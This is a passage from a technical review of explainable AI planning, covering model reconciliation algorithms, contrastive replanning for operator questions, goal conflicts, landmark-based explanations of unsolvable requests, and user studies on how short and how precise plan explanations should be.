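Deciding whether there is an explanation with at most *k* clauses is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes whose first level includes NP. This is probably harder than set cover, where it is easy to check whether a few phrases cover every room. To check whether a few clauses explain a plan, a program has to show that, given those clauses, no combination of true and false values makes the claim false. Even the generator's 13 variables have 8,192 combinations. The problem therefore combines a search for at most *k* clauses with a proof that every combination fails for them.

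Algorithm 2 cannot avoid this worst case, but it breaks the problem into SAT and hitting-set questions, for which good solvers exist. Vasileiou and colleagues compared it with the 2017 search on 12 standard planning problems, four each on stacking blocks, deliveries and planetary rovers. They damaged the operator's model in eight ways and limited each run to 1,500 seconds on a laptop. The 2017 program could not handle missing facts in the initial state, and it had errors when all effects or all actions were missing, so the comparison covers only five kinds of damage.

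| Missing from every action in the operator's model | Algorithm 2 faster | 2017 search faster | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One precondition | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| One effect | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| One precondition and one effect | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Several preconditions and effects | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All preconditions | 12 | 0 | 0 |

With several preconditions and effects missing, the 2017 search ran out of time on all 12 problems, while Algorithm 2 took between 0.2 and 137 seconds. With one precondition and one effect missing, the faster method depended on the problem. Algorithm 2 took 0.8 seconds on a rover problem and the 2017 search took 125, but on the hardest blocks problem Algorithm 2 took 125 seconds and the 2017 search took 9.5.

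On that blocks problem, Algorithm 2 took 125 to 150 seconds to find explanations of five to eight clauses for several kinds of damage. When every action was missing, it timed out, the only time it did so in 96 planning runs. Longer explanations do not necessarily take longer to find. When the operator lacked only facts about the initial state, Algorithm 2 found a 12-clause explanation in half a second.

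It is unclear whether the two programs in this comparison minimised the same quantity. The 2017 search counts general corrections, such as a missing precondition of an action, while Algorithm 2 counts clauses about particular steps. Yet the paper lists one explanation size for both.

Vasileiou and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 on 48 SAT competition cases unrelated to planning. It finished 46 of them. The longest explanation it found had 708 clauses, which is too many for any operator to use, even though no shorter explanation exists for that case.

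### Long plans and long explanations

The 2022 paper uses a different algorithm, which keeps a queue of possible explanations, tries the one with the lowest cost and, if that fails, extends it by one statement in every possible way. Before the search, the program replaces any operator statement that is false in the plan's history with the planner's version. Such a statement must be wrong, because a fixed plan in a problem without chance has only one possible history. This step cut the time for one purchasing problem from 1,200 seconds to 70, but it can add corrections that the operator didn't need.

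Vasileiou and colleagues varied the length of the plan and of the explanation separately in BlocksWorld:

| Steps in plan | Explanation size | 2017 search | 2022 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
| 6 | 10 | 500 seconds | 1 second |
| 26 | 2 | 1 second | 70 seconds |
| 26 | 10 | Did not finish | 85 seconds |

The 2017 search slows down as explanations get longer because it has more combinations of corrections to try, while the Boolean encoding slows down as plans get longer because each step adds another copy of every variable. The 2017 search is therefore better when one small correction is enough to explain a long plan to an operator. It was faster in most cases, except when the operator's model was missing both preconditions and effects. In a 2023 summary of the paper, Vasileiou and colleagues describe Algorithm 2 as the more efficient way to find minimal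 explanations.

The researchers also noticed a bias in their tests. Random damage to the operator's model rarely made the operator expect a shorter plan, so most of the explanations covered why the plan works rather than why it is the best. The 2021 benchmark damaged models in much the same way and probably has the same bias. When the researchers deliberately gave the operator six shorter plans that would not work, the 2017 search took over 1,200 seconds and the 2022 algorithm took 11 to 13 seconds. With ten such plans, the 2022 algorithm took about 14 minutes and the 2017 search did not finish.

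### Continuous time

Many plans involve durations and quantities such as fuel. The 2022 paper covers these with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT to include numeric variables. A statement can then describe how much fuel a truck burns per mile.

The SMT encoding uses "happenings", the moments at which something changes, instead of numbered steps, and each happening has its own time. An action with a duration becomes an instantaneous start, an instantaneous end and a process between them. The process changes quantities continuously and counts down the remaining time, and the action cannot end until the countdown is over. Events, such as a truck stalling when its tank is empty, happen automatically when their conditions hold.

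This invalidates the test for optimality. Suppose a car has to cover a certain distance and stop. The fastest plan accelerates as many times as possible up to the halfway point and then brakes repeatedly, but the plan with the fewest happenings accelerates once and brakes once, and takes much longer. A faster plan may therefore exist even if the goal is false at every earlier happening. For these problems, Vasileiou and colleagues explain only why a plan works.

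The tests covered eight kinds of hybrid problem. Most explanations took less than a second to find, the slowest took 38 seconds, and none had more than eight parts. No other program could produce such explanations at the time, so there was nothing to compare these results with.

### What should an explanation cost?

The number of new clauses is only one possible cost. The 2022 paper proposes three, which give different results for the two explanations in the corridor problem. (A literal is a variable or its negation, so "*a* or *b*" has two.)

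| Cost | Shut door: C1, C2, C3 | No ramp: C1, C4, C5 |
|---|---|---|
| All clauses | 3 | 3 |
| Clauses new to the operator | 2 | 3 |
| Literals | 5 | 5 |

The explanation about the door is the shortest only by the count of new clauses, because it builds on something the operator already knows. The other two counts also include steps this operator could fill in, so they would suit a record for someone whose knowledge is uncertain.

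None of these costs depends on how firmly the operator holds their beliefs. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give each of the operator's statements a weight. The probability of a possible state of the world is proportional to exp(*W*), where *W* is the total weight of the statements that are true in it. They measure how much an explanation *E* helps by

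gain = log₂(*P*(φ given *E*) / *P*(φ))

They add to this a multiple of *P*(*E*), the probability that the operator would assign to the explanation itself. In one of their examples, accepting an explanation would raise the operator's probability for the claim from 50% to 100%. But the explanation conflicts with the operator's beliefs, and the operator would give it less than a 10% chance. The planner therefore also has to tell the operator which belief to drop, which raises the explanation's probability to 50%. The algorithms adapt the 2021 method and still use correction sets.

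Other researchers have worked on the component problems. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) addresses the type of calculation in line 8 of Algorithm 2. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) uses answer set programming, which states a problem as a list of logical rules, to find minimal unsatisfiable sets. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* uses neural networks to list such sets faster. These improvements should carry over to planning, but the main published timings for planning explanations still seem to date from 2021 and 2022.

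### Are the fewest clauses the easiest to follow?

In the 2022 paper's generator example, the operator has no statements about turning the generator off. A person without them would see no way to reach the goal. In the logic, though, missing statements mean fewer restrictions, so *has run* could become true at any time and a one-step plan looks possible.

Two clauses are enough to rule this out. The generator can have run by time 1 only if someone turned it off at step 0, and nobody can turn it off at step 0 unless it is already running. These clauses meet the paper's formal definition of an explanation, but the operator still hasn't learned that turning the generator off achieves the goal. Vasileiou and colleagues give a longer explanation that includes every missing statement. An older logical method that Sarwar describes would also fill this gap, because it answers "Why this action?" with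 a chain of causes from the action to the goal.

Those two clauses also apply only to step 0. Clauses tied to a step can show why something was true at that moment, which is useful when an operator asks about one odd event. But people usually learn general rules, such as "You can't turn off a generator that isn't running." The encoding repeats this rule for each step, so it becomes two clauses in a two-step plan and 26 in a 26-step plan. The 2022 algorithm therefore groups the copies of a statement from different steps and treats them as one, which also reduces the number of combinations it has to search.

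Even with sensible units, the smallest explanation may not be the clearest. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) show two explanations for the same Sudoku cell. One uses four filled-in cells and three rules, and the other uses eight cells and one rule. They consider the second easier to understand, although it has nine parts instead of seven. A person can check it by looking at a single row, column or block.

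Their system learns which kinds of parts each person finds easy by asking them to choose between two explanations at a time. Thirty participants tested it on Sudoku. After 10 choices, they still preferred the smallest explanations to the learned ones, by 52% to 25%. After 30 choices, they preferred the learned ones in about 71% of cases. The study measured only preference, so participants may have understood the smallest explanations just as well.

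In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), by contrast, participants clearly preferred shorter explanations of a meeting schedule, especially when the difference in length was large. The two results are compatible if length matters most when people compare explanations of the same kind, but the kind of reasoning matters more when the lengths are close, such as seven parts and nine.

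The number of clauses in an explanation is also a poor guide to how much thinking it requires. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* notes that its minimum number of clues is not the number of reasoning steps. Some systems therefore split a proof into small steps, each using only a few rules and the results of earlier steps. According to *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025), most algorithms for this minimise the number of rules in each step. The whole explanation may be longer, but the operator can stop reading at the step that answers their question.

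## How does a planner answer "why not do it my way?"

When an operator asks "why not do it my way?", the planner can turn the suggestion into a constraint, plan again and show the two plans side by side. This addresses the one alternative the operator has in mind, rather than comparing the plan with every alternative as a proof of optimality does.

In the corridor example, the operator asks why the robot doesn't take the short corridor, so the planner adds a requirement that it must. The shortest plan is then to clear the rubble and drive through, which takes 7 moves, compared with 5 for the detour. The new plan includes a 4-move step for clearing the rubble, so the operator learns that there is rubble, that the robot can clear it, and how long that takes. These facts make all three corrections to the operator's picture of the task, and the planner didn't need to know what the operator believed.

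*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach in detail. Unlike model reconciliation, the approach assumes only that the operator and the planner use the same names for actions, facts and objects.

### From a question to a constraint

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 151 were contrastive questions about the plans, which fell into seven types. For each type, the researchers worked out a change to the planning model that forces the planner to do what the question suggests.

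| Question | Times asked | What the system adds to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Why do this at all? | 75 | A fact that is true at the start and that the action makes false. The goal requires it to be true. |
| Why do this now and not that? | 35 | A new initial state, which results from following the plan up to that point and then taking the operator's action |
| Why not do this? | 17 | A fact that only this action makes true. The goal requires it. |
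| Why in this order? | 10 | A fact that one action makes true and the other needs |
| Why outside this time window? | 6 | A permission that the action needs and that holds only during the window |
| Why not earlier or later? | 6 | A similar permission, plus the requirement that the action happens |
| Why not in this time window as well? | 2 | A compulsory copy of the action that works only during the window |

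For the corridor, the system adds a fact called *took short corridor*. It is false at the start, taking the short corridor makes it true, and the goal now requires it. The planner needs no changes because the result is an ordinary planning problem. The added constraint can only rule plans out, so any plan for the new problem also works in the original one, and a separate program checks that it does.

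The paper's main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets in about 20 minutes. Near the end of its work, Tom drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 for no obvious reason. If the operator asks why and the planner looks for a plan without that step, the best one it finds takes 23.5 minutes. Without the move, Tom would be standing in front of shelf 1, where Jerry has to unload.

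The planner may also satisfy a constraint in a way the operator didn't intend. Suppose the operator asks why Jerry doesn't deliver the pallets in the opposite order. In the new plan, Jerry delivers only the pallet that was supposed to come first, and Tom delivers the other. This satisfies the constraint because Jerry never delivers the other pallet, so he can't deliver it too early. The operator would have to ask again and require Jerry to make both deliveries.

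Suggesting an extra action can lead to a similar problem. When the operator asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner adds that action and then continues as before, so the plan takes 3 minutes longer and nobody uses the shelf. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter constraint, under which the suggested action has to contribute to a goal. The planner met this constraint by adding a pointless stop, in which Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again before delivering it. This plan took 29 minutes. Comparing the original plan with one like this makes the operator's idea look worse than it may be.

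### The effect on planning time

Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions on 12 standard planning problems. For each problem, they compared the time to the first plan with and without the question's constraint. The median change ranged from 60 seconds faster to just under 4 seconds slower across the problems, while individual questions ranged from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower. A constraint can speed up planning because it removes dead ends from the search.

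These times are for the first plan the planner found, which may be far from the best. To compare plan costs fairly, the operator has to give the planner as much time for the alternative as it had for the original, which was three minutes for most problems in these tests.

The planner found no plan in the allotted time for 86 of the 840 questions. It failed on 30 of the 120 questions that asked it to leave an action out, the type people asked most often, compared with 56 of the other 720. Some of the questions it failed on may have had no possible plan, but the planner couldn't prove it, so the operator would only have learned that it had run out of time.

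On the harder problems, many constraints led to better plans than the original. One question led to a plan about a third shorter, even though a program had picked the suggested action at random. Planners for problems with time and numbers often can't guarantee the best plan, so "why not do it my way?" is sometimes a good suggestion. An explanation system that always justified the original plan would miss these improvements.

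### Asking again

One comparison often leads to another question, so Krarup and colleagues built the system around a loop:

1. The operator picks a plan and asks a question about it.
2. The system adds the constraint to that plan's model.
3. The planner solves the new problem.
4. The system checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The operator sees both plans, with added, removed and rescheduled actions in different colours.
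6. The operator stops, asks about the new plan or goes back to an earlier one.

An operator can combine several simple constraints to express a request that no single question in the system covers. For example, an operator may feel that a pallet takes too long to get from one shelf to another. The system has no constraint on the time between two actions, but the operator can move the first action later and the second earlier until the gap is acceptable. In principle, enough constraints can single out any valid plan.

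Krarup and colleagues tested whether planning gets slower as constraints accumulate by asking up to 12 random questions in a row about each of 30 problems. The planner answered all 12 within the five-minute limit on 20 of the problems. Participants in their user study asked roughly five questions, and the planner answered fewer than five on only three problems. Failures usually came from one difficult constraint rather than the number of constraints. The researchers left out questions that replace one action with another, because those fix the first part of the plan and make the remaining problem smaller.

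The loop can end with the operator accepting the original plan, accepting an alternative or rejecting them all. The system can't determine which has happened, or whether the operator now understands the task better.

Sarwar applies the same loop to hybrid systems. The system handles questions about when an action happens, or whether it is in the plan, much as before. For a question such as "why not finish sooner?", it looks for the best alternative by bisection. It sets a limit, plans again and uses the result to halve the remaining range.

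Hybrid planning is undecidable in general, so when the planner returns nothing, the operator can't tell whether the suggestion is impossible or the search has failed. Sarwar's framework also tries to prove that no plan exists by checking everything the system could do within a bounded number of steps. If the proof succeeds, the operator knows that no plan exists within that bound, but a longer one still might.

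### When the suggestion is only part of a plan

Operators may have several actions in mind without a complete plan. RADAR-X, which Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues describe in *RADAR-X* (2022), accepts a list of actions in a preferred order and lets the planner fill in the rest. In the main example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, is planning how to put out a small fire. The chief wants four actions in the plan:

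- Send small fire engines.
- Send big fire engines.
- Post on social media.
- Address the media in person.

In the planner's model, the chief can't send both kinds of engine. A social media post also rules out a separate address, because the media will pick up the news from the post. The chief doesn't know either of these things.

RADAR-X first explains why the suggestion fails. It looks for the smallest set of corrections *E* such that

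*C*(π′, *M*ₒ + *E*) = ∞ for every plan π′ that contains the suggested actions in the suggested order

As in model reconciliation, *M*ₒ is the operator's model, and an infinite cost means that the plan doesn't work. In the example, one correction is enough, and RADAR-X tells the chief that the post rules out the address. This is shorter than an explanation of why the whole plan is optimal, but it doesn't correct the chief's mistake about the engines. Unlike replanning, it also requires a model of what the chief believes.

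Finding this explanation took 51 seconds. To save time, RADAR-X can replace the full planner with a rough test of whether the goal is unreachable, and make the test more precise only when necessary. It still finds a valid explanation whenever one exists, but not always the shortest.

RADAR-X then treats the suggestion as evidence of what the chief wants, and has three ways to use it:

- **Closest plan.** The planner may skip a suggested action, but at a high cost, so it keeps as many as it can. In the example, it keeps the small engines and the address.
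- **Conflict sets.** The chief sees each group of actions that can't go together, here the two kinds of engine and the two kinds of announcement, and picks from each.
- **Plausible sets.** The chief chooses from the largest combinations that do work. There are four in this case, one for each way of resolving the two conflicts.

The closest plan needs no further input, but it may drop the actions the chief cares about most. The other two approaches leave that choice to the chief. Each took about 30 seconds for this suggestion and 8 or 9 seconds for a suggestion with a single conflict. Both search through subsets of the suggested actions, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

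Valmeekam and colleagues also ran a study with 35 students, in which the system's plan looked invalid until the students learned two facts about the task. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system hadn't chosen their plan and 20 asked why it had chosen its own. Students who asked the second question got both facts at once, and 42% accepted the plan. Among students who got one fact and then asked for the other, 83% accepted it. This could mean people take in corrections more easily one at a time, but the students chose their own question, and those who asked about their own plan may have differed from the others to begin with.

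### Why is the other plan worse?

Replanning shows that an alternative is worse, but the operator may still have to work out why. With two corridors, this is easy. In the warehouse, the operator has to compare two schedules of a dozen or so actions and notice that Tom is in Jerry's way. The two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to the question, because the constraint doesn't require the planner to keep everything else the same.

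In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) look for the cause of a difference in plan cost by simplifying the task. Their program removes a detail from both the original problem and the constrained one, solves each again and compares the costs. If the costs no longer differ, that detail was a cause of the difference. Such a simplification, called an abstraction, allows every plan that worked before and usually some new ones.

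In their example, a driver has to deliver meat and cereal from a depot to two different places, using either a refrigerated truck or an ordinary one. The meat spoils after 22 minutes without refrigeration. The refrigerated truck can deliver the cereal first and finish in 25 minutes. The operator wants to use the ordinary truck, which has to deliver the meat first and takes 35 minutes. The program can remove facts, preconditions, action durations, or events that happen at fixed times.

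In two papers from 2026, Krarup and colleagues score each removal with two measures:

convergence = 1 − (cost gap after the removal / cost gap before it)

perturbation = (cost of the original plan − cost of the best plan for the original problem after the removal) / cost of the original plan

| Detail removed | Either truck allowed | Ordinary truck only | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
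| None | 25 minutes | 35 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Meat spoils after 22 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Driving takes time | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1 | Almost 1 |

Both removals close the gap, but only the first gives a useful answer: the ordinary truck is slower because the meat would spoil. The second amounts to saying that the choice of truck wouldn't matter if driving were instantaneous. A good explanation should therefore have a convergence of 1 and as little perturbation as possible. Krarup, Coles and colleagues found in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026) that people tend to pick causes of this kind when they explain such differences themselves.

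In the corridor example, removing the rubble lets the robot finish in 3 moves with or without the operator's constraint, so the rubble fully explains the difference. But this explanation has a perturbation of (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, because the robot would no longer choose the detour. Most people would give the answer "there is rubble", so a low perturbation score is useful for choosing between explanations, but requiring one is too strict.

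#### Too many explanations

The 2024 program tries single removals first, then pairs, and so on. For the truck problem, it tested 585 combinations, and 489 of them closed the gap. Eight were equally good under the program's criteria of few removals and little change to the original plan's cost.

The first of the eight was absurd because it removed the facts about which goods are in which truck, so the refrigerated truck could keep the meat cold from the depot while the ordinary truck delivered it. This takes only one removal and leaves the original plan at 25 minutes, so the program ranked it equal to the answer about spoilage. The program can check how long a plan takes, but not whether a person would find a change sensible.

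The search is also slow, because each combination requires solving two planning problems. It found its first answer to the truck question in 20 seconds. The slowest case was a planetary rover that wasn't allowed to sample soil or rock. No plan could meet this constraint, which the method treats as an infinitely worse plan. The program took almost three hours to trace this to two preconditions, the equipment for soil and the equipment for rock. Krarup and colleagues point out that ground teams often spend several hours planning one day of a rover's work, so they might accept such a wait, but it would be too long for an operator in a burning building.

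*Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version. It skips any combination that contains a smaller one that already works, stops adding removals once they lower the original plan's cost, and tests the most promising removals first. The best ordering, which starts with removals that change few of the plan's actions, cut the average time to a first answer from 323 seconds to 218. The 323-second version already skipped unnecessary combinations, so the reduction comes from the ordering alone. Most of the time is still spent solving planning problems, which limits how much a better ordering can save. The answer about the refrigerated truck would still pass, since it needs one removal and has no perturbation.

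### When the robot can't do everything

Sometimes the operator suggests another goal rather than another route. Suppose a rescue robot has 8 moves left. Treating a victim takes 5, surveying a room takes 3 and photographing a stairwell takes 4. The robot plans to treat the victim and survey the room, and the operator asks why it won't photograph the stairwell.

| Goals | Moves needed | Possible with 8? |
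|---|---|---|
| Treat and survey | 8 | Yes |
| Survey and photograph | 7 | Yes |
| Treat and photograph | 9 | No |
| All three | 12 | No |

Replanning would produce a plan in which the robot photographs the stairwell and surveys the room. The operator would see that this plan leaves the victim untreated, but might wonder whether another plan could include both the photograph and the treatment. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) answers with a property shared by all possible plans. If the robot takes the photograph, it can't treat the victim, so the answer to "Why no photograph?" is "Because the victim would go untreated."

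This answer comes from a goal conflict, a set of goals that no plan can achieve together but that becomes achievable if the robot drops any one of them. The only conflict here is between treating and photographing. The robot can't achieve all three goals either, but they don't count as a conflict because treating and photographing would still be incompatible if the robot dropped the survey. The explanation therefore leaves the survey out.

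In general, if *A* is the set of goals the operator asks for, the explanation has the form

every plan that achieves all of *A* misses at least one goal in *B*

Eifler and colleagues prove that such a statement is true and as short as possible exactly when *A* and *B* together make up a goal conflict. One conflict can therefore answer several questions. In their example, a truck has enough fuel to deliver any two of three packages. The only conflict contains all three, and it can be divided between *A* and *B* in eight ways. An operator who asks about one package is told that the truck would have to leave one of the other two, and an operator who asks about two is told that it would have to leave the third.

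The goals can be places, tasks, or conditions on the actions a plan uses, such as "avoid the east stairs". Eifler and colleagues convert these conditions into ordinary goals, so operators can ask what they would have to give up to satisfy a preference.

#### Finding every conflict

A program can find all the conflicts by starting with the full set of goals and removing one at a time:

1. It asks the planner whether the robot can achieve all three goals. It can't, so the program tests each pair.
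2. The robot can treat and survey, and it can survey and photograph, so the program leaves those pairs alone.
3. The robot can't treat and photograph, so the program tests each of these goals separately.
4. The robot can achieve either one alone, so treating and photographing are a conflict.

This takes six calls to the planner. The program can also start with no goals and add one at a time. This is quicker than starting from the full set when the robot can achieve only a few of its goals, but slower when it can achieve most of them.

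Either way, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of goals in the worst case, because each subset of goals may need its own planning run. To save work, Eifler and colleagues reuse what the planner has learned about dead ends in one subset when testing the next.

Answering a single question takes less computation than listing every conflict. The program makes the goals in the question compulsory and searches only subsets of the others, so each goal in the question halves the number of subsets to check. Eifler and colleagues found that computing every conflict was reasonably feasible on their test problems and that answering a single question was much easier.

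Goal conflicts have the same structure as the minimal unsatisfiable sets that SAT-based methods use, with goals in place of clauses. To get a workable set of goals, the operator has to drop at least one goal from every conflict, which is a hitting-set problem. In the rescue example, they can drop either the treatment or the photograph. The list of conflicts therefore shows the options, and the operator decides which goals matter most.

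Telling an operator that two goals conflict doesn't explain why they conflict. The operator learns that the robot can't both treat the victim and photograph the stairwell, but not that one more move would let it do both. In 2022, Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank addressed this by relaxing the constraints behind a conflict. For an operator who could bring the robot a fresh battery, knowing that it is one move short may be the most useful part of the answer.

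### When nothing would work

A request can also fail without competing with any other goal. Suppose the operator asks the robot to photograph a dark basement. The robot first has to turn on the power in the switch room, which is locked. If the planner answered only "There is no plan", it would be correct, but the operator wouldn't know what to do about it.

Sreedharan and colleagues look for the point at which every attempt gets stuck. Their method, which they also apply to an operator's constraints in *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), combines abstraction with landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. For the basement, the method works like this:

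1. It removes facts that make no difference, such as the smoke and the battery level. There is still no plan, so the explanation can ignore them.
2. It removes the facts about locked doors, and now there is a plan. The locks must be part of the problem.
3. It lists the landmarks of this easier version in order. The robot must be in the switch room, then the power must be on, and then the robot must be in the basement.
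4. It puts the locks back and looks for the first landmark that the robot can't reach.

The robot can explain that it needs to turn on the power in the switch room but can't get in because the door is locked. The operator can then send someone with a key. An older method, which Göbelbecker and colleagues published in 2010, searches directly for a change to the initial state that would make a plan possible, such as an unlocked door.

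As Krarup and colleagues note, the method simplifies a problem only by removing kinds of fact, so it can't identify a deadline or an action's duration as the obstacle. Their own search can, because it also removes deadlines and durations. *Why Couldn't You do that?* mentions two other gaps: the method doesn't cover requests that are possible but too expensive, and somebody still has to turn the operator's question into a formal constraint. An expert can write the constraint directly, but most operators would need software to translate their question from ordinary language.

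Sarwar uses a similar idea for hybrid systems. The program finds the waypoints that all the possible routes to the goal share by solving a longest common subsequence problem, which means finding the longest series of items that appears in the same order in every list. It then checks whether the system can reach each waypoint while speeds, fuel and other quantities stay within their real limits. Another of Sarwar's methods uses linear programming to find a minimal conflict between numerical limits.

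Some operators know all the facts but can't see why a request fails, because the reasoning is too long to follow. In 2025, Sreedharan and colleagues used similar simplifications for people who can't reason through the model as far as the planner can.

### What each method keeps small

These methods all give brief answers, but they measure brevity differently:

| Method | What the operator gets | What the method keeps small | Planning problems to solve |
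|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | A second plan | The cost of that plan | One for each question |
| RADAR-X explanation | Corrections that rule out the suggestion | The number of corrections | One for each set of corrections tested |
| Abstraction search | The details that cause the difference | The number of details removed | Two for each combination tested |
| Goal conflicts | The goals the operator would have to give up | The set of goals in conflict | Up to 2ⁿ for *n* goals |
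| Landmarks | The first milestone the robot can't reach | The kinds of fact left in the model | One for each simplified model or milestone tested |

Replanning is the only one of these methods not designed to shorten the explanation. The optimal alternative may differ from the original plan in every step, while a slightly suboptimal one might differ in only two and be much easier to compare.

"Smallest" has two meanings here. The abstraction search tries single details before pairs, so its first answer contains as few details as possible. A goal conflict is smallest only in the sense that removing any one goal would resolve it. One conflict may therefore contain two goals and another five, and the operator may need to hear about the larger one if it contains the goal they asked about.

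## Are shorter explanations better, and in what form?

Nearly every method so far minimises some aspect of the explanation, on the assumption that operators are better off with less to read. Few studies have tested this assumption. Several of them asked people which explanation they preferred, but people can prefer an explanation without understanding it.

### Exact words, loose words and numbers

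SPEAR picks the shortest warning even if it overstates the danger, so it only works if people can cope with imprecise wording. Tabrez and colleagues asked 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics from outside the project to compare it with the alternatives.

Each participant did five tasks online. In each task they saw a picture of someone with a goal, such as crossing a grid cheaply or rescuing victims from a burning building, and chose the best action without knowing all the details. They then saw the best behaviour, along with three messages that might have led to it, and ranked the messages on six measures: usefulness, conciseness, comprehension, mental effort, help with decisions and interpretability. For a robot clearing a table, the messages gave the following information:

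- Numbers: the coordinates at which objects 1 and 5 bring bad rewards.
- Exact wording: the red cereal and the purple cereal should not go in the trash.
- Loosened wording: cereals should not go in the trash.

Loosened wording generally ranked best, and nine of the 12 participants said they would choose it for further tasks. The table shows the number of measures, out of six, on which one wording did significantly better than another.

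| Task | Loosened or numbers? | Loosened or exact? | Exact or numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | Loosened on 4 | Not reported | Numbers on 1 |
| Second navigation task | Not reported | Loosened on 6 | Numbers on 6 |
| First fire rescue | Loosened on 6 | Loosened on 2 | Exact on 5 |
| Second fire rescue | Loosened on 6 | Loosened on 2 | Exact on 5 |
| Clearing a table | Loosened on 6 | Loosened on 6 | Exact on 6 |

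In the navigation tasks, raw numbers worked better than exact wording, so putting an explanation into words does not always improve it. Tabrez and colleagues think this is because the tasks were simple. A coordinate is easy to find on a small grid, and an exact description in words may take longer to work through. In the fire rescues, which are closest to an operator's work, words clearly worked better than numbers, but making the wording less exact helped on only two measures.

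A sample of 12 people can reveal little besides large differences. When nine of 12 choose loosened wording, the true share among such researchers could be anywhere from 43% to 95%. Even the low end is above the third expected from random choices, but the result doesn't establish a majority. Five tasks, six measures and three pairs of messages make 90 comparisons, of which four or five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if wording made no difference. The main statistical test also assumes the three rankings are independent, although each person ranked the messages against one another. The overall preference for loosened wording is probably real because it appears in all five tasks, but the individual entries in the table are less reliable.

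The study also can't show that loosened wording is easier to understand. Participants ranked the messages on "comprehension" but weren't tested on it. They had already seen the right answer, so the loosened message would have looked like the same information in fewer words. Someone who didn't know the answer might have taken "cereals" to include an empty box that belonged in the trash. The loosened message was also shorter and more general than the exact one, so it is unclear whether people liked it for being shorter or for being more general.

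### One reason or several examples

*Why Couldn't You do that?*, a 2019 study of unsolvable requests, is the kind of evidence people often have in mind when they say that users want concise explanations. About 120 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read a dialogue about moving a package. Bob presents a plan, Alice asks for a different kind of plan, and Bob has to explain why there isn't one. The participants chose the explanation they preferred.

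Bob could name the landmark, or necessary milestone, that no plan can reach. He could also show how one or more example plans fail. The study ran two experiments with different options:

| Explanation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark only | 51% | 31% |
| Landmark and one failed plan | 44% | 44% |
| One failed plan | Not offered | 25% |
| Three failed plans | 5% | Not offered |

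In the first experiment, 94.8% of the 39 usable responses were for one of the two options that the researchers counted as concise. Random choices would have given 67%, so this is a clear preference. But the list of three failed plans was both the longest option and the only one without a landmark, so it was the only one that gave no general reason. People may have rejected it because three failures don't show that a fourth plan would fail too.

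In the second experiment, which had about 60 usable responses, the most popular option was the longest one. A single example adds only a sentence or two and gives the listener something concrete to check the reason against. Together, the two experiments suggest that people want a reason and that many also want one example. They don't show that people always want the shortest explanation. They also don't show which explanation people understood best, because nobody had to act on what they read.

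### How do people explain plans themselves?

In a 2026 study, Krarup and colleagues asked people to write the explanations themselves. They wanted to know whether people explain why one plan is worse than another the way the researchers' program does, by picking out the details of the task that cause the difference.

They recruited 20 people online, from carers to software engineers, and gave each four problems about delivering food, taking pictures with a satellite, building houses and collecting samples with a rover. Participants saw the best plan for each problem in words and as a diagram, then explained why each of two constraints made the plan worse or the problem impossible to solve. This produced 160 explanations of between 7 and 88 words, most of them a couple of sentences long.

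Two people independently picked out the reasons in each explanation. The researchers then removed the matching detail from a formal model of the problem and checked whether the two plans became equally good. They found at least one such reason in 151 explanations (94%), and 265 reasons in all.

| What happens when the detail is removed | Number of reasons |
|---|---|
| The difference disappears and the original plan's cost stays the same | 127 |
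| The difference disappears but the original plan's cost changes | 32 |
| Part of the difference disappears | 58 |
| The difference stays the same | 48 |

The 94% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the coding was generous. One participant wrote that the rover took longer because it had to drive three times instead of twice. This only describes the two plans, but it counted because removing the driving time from the model would shrink the difference. Almost any answer that mentions a feature of the task could count this way. A more informative result is that 123 of the 160 explanations gave a cause, while 37 only described how the plans differed.

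Krarup and colleagues expected people to give a single reason, but only 71 of the 151 explanations had exactly one, while 43 had two, 30 had three and seven had more. The researchers still recommend that programs keep their explanations minimal. That may be good advice, but the study only partly supports it, since people often added a second or third reason without being required to.

People's explanations were also wrong fairly often. Of the 48 reasons that made no difference, 27 came from one question about why it takes longer to use a different instrument on the satellite. Many participants blamed the time needed to turn the extra instrument on, calibrate it and turn it off, but the satellite can do these things while it is busy with something else. A program that learned to imitate human explanations would probably learn this mistake too, whereas a program that tests each reason against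 the model would reject it.

### Turning a plan into sentences

A planner's output is usually a list of commands, such as "goto robot1 entrance hall". In 2022, Canal, Krivić and colleagues, in *PlanVerb*, presented a program that turns such a list into English:

1. Someone who knows the task tags each action with a verb, a subject and any other phrases it needs. The tags for "goto" might be "go", "travel" or "move", the name of the robot, and "to the" followed by a place.
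2. The program merges similar actions. If a robot goes from the entrance to the hall and then from the hall to the stairs, the text says that it goes from the entrance to the stairs via the hall.
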